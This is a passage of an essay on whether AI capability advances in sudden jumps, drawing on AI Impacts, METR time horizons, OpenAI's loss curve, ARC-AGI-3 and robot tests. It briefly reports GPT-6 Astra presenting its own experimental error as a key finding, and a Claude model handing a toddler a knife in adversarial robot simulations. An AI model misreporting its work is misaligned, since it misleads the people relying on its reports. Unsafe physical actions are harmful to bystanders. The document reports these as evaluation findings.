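The wider study covered 37 or 38 trends (Grace gives both numbers). Ten events clearly broke a trend, each worth more than a century of earlier progress. Another five clear jumps were worth between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events put a trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier records were too noisy or sparse for this to mean much. About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump.

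The large jumps had quite different causes:

| Event | What jumped | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power relative to TNT, from about 2 to about 4,500 | New physics, a chain reaction with a threshold, and enormous investment |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing, to about four times that of the fastest liner | Aircraft were already fast but had lacked the range |
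| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Shortest time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York, from about 14 hours to 24 minutes | A missile has to fly very fast to go that far |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction, from around 30 to over 90 kelvin | A class of materials that physicists hadn't expected to work |
| The Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by a projectile, from about 1 mile to 25 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians; earlier armies may have had no use for such a gun |

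The transatlantic flight of 1919 is probably the most useful comparison for AI. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner six years later. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only slightly ahead of the trend. But it couldn't, and aircraft kept getting faster until 1919, when one had the range. Years of steady improvement then appeared in the transatlantic record all at once. Anyone who had followed speed and range separately could have seen this coming. Similarly, an AI system that improves steadily at programming but can't yet remember a project from week to week might suddenly become useful for long projects once it can.

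The size of a jump can depend heavily on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship, was about five times as heavy as any ship before it. Grace estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

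AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions for trends to study, many of them from people it had asked for possible jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). Because the trends weren't chosen at random, AI Impacts (2015) treats the frequency of jumps it found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Features of individual products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps of any size, while the other measures had 0.7. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jump.

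Even the upper bound gives very different estimates for AI depending on whether jumps are counted by time or by progress. Large, clear jumps occurred at about 0.1% per trend per year, which would give any one measure of AI about a 2% chance of such a jump in twenty years. But some of the trends go back thousands of years and include long periods in which hardly anything changed. About 14% of all the progress in the study came in large jumps. That figure is probably the better guide for a field improving as fast as AI, though it averages over very different technologies, including bridges, guns and telegraphs.

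AI Impacts also leaves out cases where a measure rises from zero, because there is no earlier progress to compare them with. Yudkowsky's examples of the first airplane and the first reactor are partly of this kind. AI Impacts replies that if a first appearance mattered much, some broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. This is reasonable, but the study still can't show how often a technology starts out powerful in a way nobody was measuring.

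### "Emergent" abilities in language models

In the early 2020s, LLMs also seemed to produce many jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. They listed dozens of examples, including one kind of arithmetic problem that the smaller versions of GPT-3 almost always got wrong and a version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better on.

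Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* whether the models' abilities had jumped or only their test scores. They found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an answer that is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the right choice first. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly with the model's size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly just by scoring them more harshly.

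The effect follows from the same arithmetic as Karpathy's march of nines. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a ten-step task in 0.8^10, or about 11%, of attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed in about 60%. The same improvement therefore looks modest on a test of single steps, but raises the success rate more than fivefold on a test of complete tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a steep rise in scores doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. The change from 11% to 60% is still real for anyone who needs the whole task done, but a developer who knows the accuracy of each step can see it coming, which makes it much less dangerous than a jump without warning.

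Later work found that partial credit doesn't remove every sudden rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models improved beyond guessing only once their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In another 2024 paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and other colleagues traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. A model's score on these tests depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one, and those for particular wrong answers are hard to forecast.

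Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability*, that no AI test has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Going from 10% to 20% on one test may be a small improvement in ability, while going from 80% to 85% on another may be a huge one. If so, scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of a jump depends on the test. Comparing steps therefore requires a unit that means something outside the test, and human working time is an obvious candidate.

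### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, attempt well-specified tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

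p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t the time a person needs, and b the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon. If b is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A model with a two-hour horizon may be able to work alone for longer than two hours, but it can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of newcomers to a project, and someone who already knows it would usually be faster.

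In January 2026, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time of the horizon at 196 days, or a little over six months, but the latest models were improving faster. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It projected a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

So far the slowdown hasn't come. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on November 20, again found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed those tasks because its older set had become unreliable above 16 hours. Progress is much faster than the long-run trend, but the new pace has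 been fairly steady.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, later tested how much of this comes from the method. He reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This could have made some of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the fast growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already past 30 minutes.

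*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's estimate of the doubling time is therefore more trustworthy than its estimate of any particular horizon. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, which could change the doubling time too.

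The more serious doubt is about work that a computer can't mark. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with companies' reports of their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon is 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. A large gap isn't surprising, because real projects are messier than METR's tasks. But if the gap keeps growing, the doubling time for real work must be longer than 3.6 months.

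Epoch AI found a similar division when it looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability. Progress on three of them, which mostly measure programming and mathematics, sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Companies train these models by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The fourth measure showed no clear acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

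### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Time horizons measure finished models. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a different record that measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage, so companies should track it.

The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has when it predicts the next piece of text. If only two options were possible and both were equally likely, the perplexity would be 2. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

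Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the losses are measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend make the new pace four to ten times the old one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

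The break may have more to do with slow progress in the years before it than with fast progress in the months after it. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with far more computing power available. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 in much the same way. Spread evenly, the whole fall in loss since late 2022 would be a little under 0.05 a year.

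This explanation is plausible because it assumes only that a known delay has ended. If it is right, the steep line will flatten once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a lasting acceleration would continue through 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may instead be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

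Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This is what one would expect if much of the break in OpenAI's curve came from catching up.

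Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns afterward. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability still rose over time when perplexity was equal, about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall.

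Capability and loss seem to change pace at different times. Capability sped up in 2024 with reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. OpenAI's loss then fell steeply in 2026, but METR finds no matching break in its own capability index or Epoch AI's. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that using them better can raise test scores without lowering loss. If so, each part may advance unevenly while overall progress stays fairly smooth, because one part speeds up as another stalls.

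### Whether a steeper slope counts as a jump

AI Impacts defines a jump as happening in a single advance, so a change of slope doesn't count as one. In OpenAI's loss record, a new model every two months would lower the loss by about 0.026 each time, which equals a little over a year of progress at the old rate. No single model would be far better than the last, but a year of such releases would equal seven years of progress at the old rate.

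Faster growth can matter more than a single jump because its effect keeps building. Suppose one measure doubles every 196 days, jumps tenfold today and then resumes its old growth. A second measure starts at the same pre-jump level and doubles every 3.6 months. The second gains a factor of about 2.8 on the first each year, so it catches up in a little over two years and then pulls ahead.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress, as AI Impacts does, also makes it very hard for a fast-moving trend to show a large one. At a doubling time of 196 days, ten years of progress is more than 18 doublings, or about a 400,000-fold gain. To count as a ten-year jump, a single release would have to take AI from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person 200 working years. AI could change the world several times over without a jump close to that size, so the lack of one in the record is weak evidence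 that AI's effects will be gradual.

Changes of slope and jumps often go together. Grace found 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, sees the same combination in Anthropic's capability scores, which jumped substantially when the larger Mythos models arrived and then rose about 1.6 times as steeply as before. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. The chart has so few models that a jump followed by a moderate slope is hard to distinguish from a steeper slope alone.

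The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the industry has sped up twice. In a comment on METR's Anthropic report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company led the industry after its own speedup, so the leading edge seemed to accelerate repeatedly. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research is probably the larger cause. Both explanations describe a faster rise in capability, and neither requires a discontinuity like the atomic bomb.

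### From Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

Progress has looked most like a jump in mathematics. The sequence starts with the Olympiad gold of July 2025. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. He had guessed that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in a plane grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, sixteen months after the Olympiad result.

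AI Impacts' method can't measure the size of this change, because for decades AI had solved no famous open problems. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tries to avoid this by counting discoveries over time and looking for changes in slope. In August it found that discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and discovery of mathematical results "somewhat", while discovery of optimizations showed no dramatic change. These findings predate the hundreds of results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month in the fall.

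Proofs are an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring. If a proof has a hundred steps and every one has to be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will produce a correct proof in only 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it will succeed in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. The model doesn't need to be that reliable if a computer can check the result. With 500 independent attempts at 0.6% each, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one correct proof. Real proofs also need new ideas, which don't come at a fixed rate per step. But the calculation shows how steady gains in reliability, together with more computing power, could take AI from proving almost no hard theorems to proving many within a year.

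So capability may well have improved quickly without a jump. The results suggest some intermediate stages. An Olympiad problem has a known solution and a time limit of a few hours. The unit distance result was new, but disproving a conjecture requires only a counterexample. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to cover infinitely many cases, and a person took part in it. These results don't form a strict scale of difficulty, since a counterexample can be harder to find than a proof, but they look more like a series of quick steps than a single jump.

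Progress looked much more abrupt to outsiders. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was internal, so the public learned what it could do from a finished result, without having watched it fail at easier problems. METR's study of discoveries counts only public ones, and METR warns that companies may be making others that they don't disclose. If a company works through a list of problems over several months and publishes everything in one day, steady progress will look like a jump. A real jump inside a laboratory would also look gradual if the company released the results one at a time.

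Some of the change could also have been sudden inside the laboratories. gw guesses that the model that solved "NS", presumably the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, was GPT-6.2 Astra or one that shared its pretraining. That would place it after the break in OpenAI's loss. OpenAI could settle this by running its older models on the same problems, with the same computing power and number of attempts. If they made no progress, the new pretraining probably took the models' mathematical ability over a threshold. If they came close, the public saw only the last part of a gradual improvement.

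## Whether superhuman ability requires a theory of the mind

As far as anyone knows, OpenAI didn't need a theory of how mathematicians think to build the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture. Yet Good, Allen and Greaves, Deutsch, LeCun and Sutton all expected human-level or superhuman machines to depend on a better understanding of the mind. They meant different things by this, and recent results are much stronger evidence against some of their claims than against others.

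### What "understanding the mind" can mean

A "theory of the mind" can mean a scientific theory of human cognition, which would explain how people perceive, remember, reason and speak. It can also mean general principles of learning, which would explain how any brain or machine acquires and uses knowledge. Or it can mean knowledge of one trained network, such as which of GPT-6 Astra's billions of parameters cause it to produce one move rather than another.

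Someone can understand a program's learning procedure, the human mind or the program's individual decisions without understanding the other two. The developers of a chess program may know exactly how it learns, have no theory of how grandmasters think, and be unable to explain why the finished program gave up a knight.

| Argument | What people would have to understand |
|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves: a "complexity brake" will slow AI | Human cognition, in detail |
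| Deutsch: AGI waits on one philosophical idea | How any mind creates explanations |
| Byrnes: a small team could make the breakthrough | The cortex's learning algorithm, a general principle that researchers would find by studying the brain |
| LeCun and Sutton: LLMs lack something essential | General principles of learning and planning |
| Sutton: people will understand AI better than they understand their children | The particular system they have trained |

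Only Allen and Greaves argue that superhuman AI requires a detailed theory of human cognition. People can build a capable network without understanding how it works, but understanding it helps them decide how far to trust it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day OpenAI released the model, Marcus (2026) complained that without a clearer idea of how it works, he felt less confident about what it can do and what new risks it brings.

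### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), based on 70 years of AI research, that general methods using computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". If computing power were fixed, putting more human knowledge into a program would be one of the few ways to improve it. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a simpler method on bigger machines eventually overtakes the program.

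He gave four examples. In 1997, a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. Researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess objected that people don't play that way. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later, but also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Computer vision researchers first designed detectors for edges and shapes by hand, and later replaced them with neural networks.

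An advantage from expert knowledge can disappear quickly as computing power grows. Suppose expert knowledge lets a program match a general method that uses ten times as much computing power. If computing power grows 3.75-fold a year, as the estimates of Genewein and colleagues imply, the general method catches up in about 21 months. If the budget stays constant and computing power grows only 1.5-fold a year, catching up takes almost six years.

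Sutton accepts that researchers could, in principle, keep the expert knowledge and add computing power, but says that time spent on one is taken from the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to make a method harder to scale up. These are tendencies, illustrated with examples he chose himself. He later told Patel that the lesson describes one period of history and doesn't have to hold for the next 70 years.

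Sutton wants a science of mind but tells researchers to stop building in "how we think we think". These positions are compatible because he distinguishes the contents of a mind, such as its ideas about space, objects and other agents, from the methods by which it finds them. He thinks the contents are endlessly complex because the world is, so researchers should build in only the methods. Giving an agent our own discoveries, he writes, "only makes it harder to see how the discovering process can be done". The science he wants is a theory of that process, which squirrels, people and machines could share. Such a theory would describe general principles of learning, whereas the essay argues against copying human cognition.

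This removes most of the conflict, though the line between method and content isn't sharp. Sutton says researchers shouldn't build in symmetries, but he approves of vision networks that use convolution. Convolution builds in a symmetry by assuming that a pattern looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's own OaK architecture also reflects a view of how minds work, and he is betting that this view is about method.

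The essay also gives a reason to doubt Sutton's claim that people will understand AI better than they understand their children because they design it. Designers choose the learning method, but training produces the contents of the mind, which Sutton himself calls "tremendously, irredeemably complex".

### Whether LLMs fit the lesson

Sutton is not sure that LLMs are an example of the lesson, though they seem to fit it perfectly and many people have cited it as a reason to make them larger. He told Patel that LLMs use massive computation and improve with more of it, up to the limits of the internet. But they also depend on a great deal of human knowledge, and they get better as people put in more, which "feels good". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them and become another instance of the lesson.

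Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* restates this argument more fully. An LLM does most of its computing after its release, when it isn't learning anything. Its training is also very inefficient, since it takes in the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. Nearly all of this data comes from people, who also build the tasks the model practices on, and human data is hard to expand.

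Patel still thinks LLMs could lead to AGI. He borrows a comparison with fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, but civilization couldn't have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Patel also notes that AlphaGo, which began with human games, was already superhuman at Go, although AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself, was better.

Patel's comparison seems right to me in one important respect. The lesson is about which method does best in the long run, and we can't use it to tell which will reach superhuman ability first.

 

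Whether LLMs count as the general method also depends on what they are compared with. They are general compared with older language programs, whose grammar rules linguists wrote by hand, but they depend on human knowledge, unlike an agent that learns everything from its own experience. No such agent yet competes with LLMs at language or programming, so Sutton could be wrong about what the first superhuman AI will look like even if his lesson is right.

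### Ability without a theory

Game programs surpassed people before anyone could explain how people play. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned, without being taught, to give up pieces for a long-term advantage in position. Sutton, who plays chess himself, told Patel he was very impressed by its patience in doing this.

Unlike a game, language has no clear winner, and Sutton says neural networks' success at language surprised him because language had "seemed different". LLMs produce sentences in dozens of languages, even though linguists still disagree about how people produce them.

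By 2026, LLM-based systems could operate computers and control a robot arm as well as write. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The results were very good after five attempts. People had wondered whether Astra could control robots because it was so good at 3D modeling.

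The mathematical results are the strongest. In the October remarks that 박 reported, even LeCun exempted mathematics and software from his claim that AI only replays human knowledge. In both fields a computer can often check the answer, so a developer can reward whatever works without knowing how good mathematicians or programmers think. This is much harder for work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

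These results refute the claim that superhuman ability in a field requires a theory of how people do it. They don't show that AI needs no new principles of learning. The network design behind LLMs and the methods of reinforcement learning had to be discovered, and more discoveries may be necessary. But researchers made many of these discoveries by trial and error, and still can't fully explain why they work so well.

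### Real work at a research group

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how well six AI models did five kinds of Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

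This doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on the length of their responses too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but crammed too much into its chart.

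In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

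These tasks come from one small organization, but they reveal a weakness that does not show up on most benchmarks. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that calls for judgment, much as one would expect if developers rely on checkable answers. The weakness may not last, though, since the best score rose by 17 points within weeks if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

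### Robots in simulated and real rooms

LeCun has long pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn to load a dishwasher in minutes and that no robot can. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that includes this task. Each LLM controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the LLM had five practice episodes and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

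| Model | Successes in 100 episodes | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. The robot's three-fingered hands may make laundry hard for anybody, so it would be useful to compare the models with a person controlling the same robot.

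Other tests show a similar gap between knowing and doing. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on four leading LLMs in another robot simulation. They beat specialized robot-control systems at following instructions and understanding space, but fell behind one of those systems at complex handling such as pouring and opening doors. One model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble.

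In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in the same everyday situations twice, once in text and once in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. As robots, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this isn't a normal failure rate. The results still support LeCun's point that a system can describe the physical world well and still misread it.

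Yet LLMs are improving fast at this too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. LLMs now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, but if solving them required a new architecture, LLMs shouldn't be catching up this quickly.

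### ARC-AGI and learning from little experience

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce that skill. He judges a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they can.

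ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares and a list of possible actions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need on their first play. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as these first-time players.

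| When | Model | Score in ARC Prize's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The December score is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter that also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the difference to the software around the model. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so using the adapter may well give the fairer comparison between models and people. The standard setup also tests whether a model can tell what is worth writing down.

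The software around a model clearly matters a lot. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. This raised scores on the public games to about 99% without changing the models' weights. Low scores in the spring therefore didn't prove that the models couldn't learn the games.

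Sutton told Patel that LLMs can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. That view is hard to maintain for ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to track the game and plan. According to figures published at launch, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, though Constantin reports that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated, but said the key question was how robust this ability is. Grid games are also much more orderly than real environments such as a kitchen.

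Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize is still trying to create such tasks. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than just known ones.

### Learning on the job

The robots and the game-playing agents learned during their tests by writing things down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open-source model and a single graphics card. The agent tries short series of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, without any training of its weights on the test games.

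Memory of this kind makes a difference. In the robot simulation that 华尔街见闻 covered, the full system put a block into a box in all four arrangements the testers tried. Without a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in only two. In the others, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

Notes work well for knowledge that fits into words or code. They are less suited to the feel of a wet plate, or to the thousands of small things an employee picks up over a year. Sutton told Patel that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, since every job has its own people and peculiarities. He thinks an agent has to learn these as it works and store them in its weights.

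Current reinforcement learning is a slow way to do that. Patel points out that an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens, but a reward at the end carries only about one bit of information. A success-or-failure reward carries a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely, and averages about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. An animal also learns from everything it sees along the way. An LLM could be trained on everything it observes too, but researchers have told Patel that the simplest version of this doesn't work well. He thinks a model might learn to decide when to retrain on what it has seen, and wouldn't be surprised if this basically reproduced continual learning.

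Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sees a more general problem. He told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He also compared two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, partly because companies design their training with the tests in mind.

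He expected a system that learns as well as a person in roughly 5 to 20 years, and said the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. So he thinks a principle of learning is missing. He treats people as proof that better generalization is possible, but he doesn't ask for a full theory of human cognition.

In a related criticism, Sutton told Patel that nothing in the standard training method makes a network generalize well, and that when one does, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did. He may be right, but if enough adjustment keeps improving generalization, companies can make progress without knowing the principle behind it.

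The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch's results fit Sutskever's diagnosis, because two models with about the same benchmark scores differed widely at real work. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit it less well, because scores rose from under 8% to over 60% in two months on games that were new to the models. Developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles, but the models would still have had to apply what they had learned to games with different rules.

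### A proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made the stronger claim that nobody can build human-like AI in any practical amount of time by training it on data, however good the data or the method.

They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people might behave in them. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves acceptably slightly more often than chance. If one in a thousand possible replies is acceptable, chance means 0.1%, and she needs to beat that by a margin that doesn't vanish too quickly as situations become more complex. The proof then goes roughly like this:

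1. Suppose an efficient learning method could always find such a program if one exists.
2. The same method could solve another problem, which is to tell whether some short program predicts a set of examples perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You would run the method and test its program on new examples.
3. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has proved that this problem is NP-hard. An efficient solution would give efficient solutions to a huge family of problems for which most computer scientists believe none exist.
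4. So, if they are right, there is no such learning method.

For an NP-hard problem, the time needed by every known general method can grow explosively with the problem's size. A 900-word conversation with only two options for each word could go in 2^900 ways, or about 10^270, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and colleagues don't deny that human cognition may be a form of computation. They think AI is useful for testing theories of the mind but can't replace such theories by learning from data.

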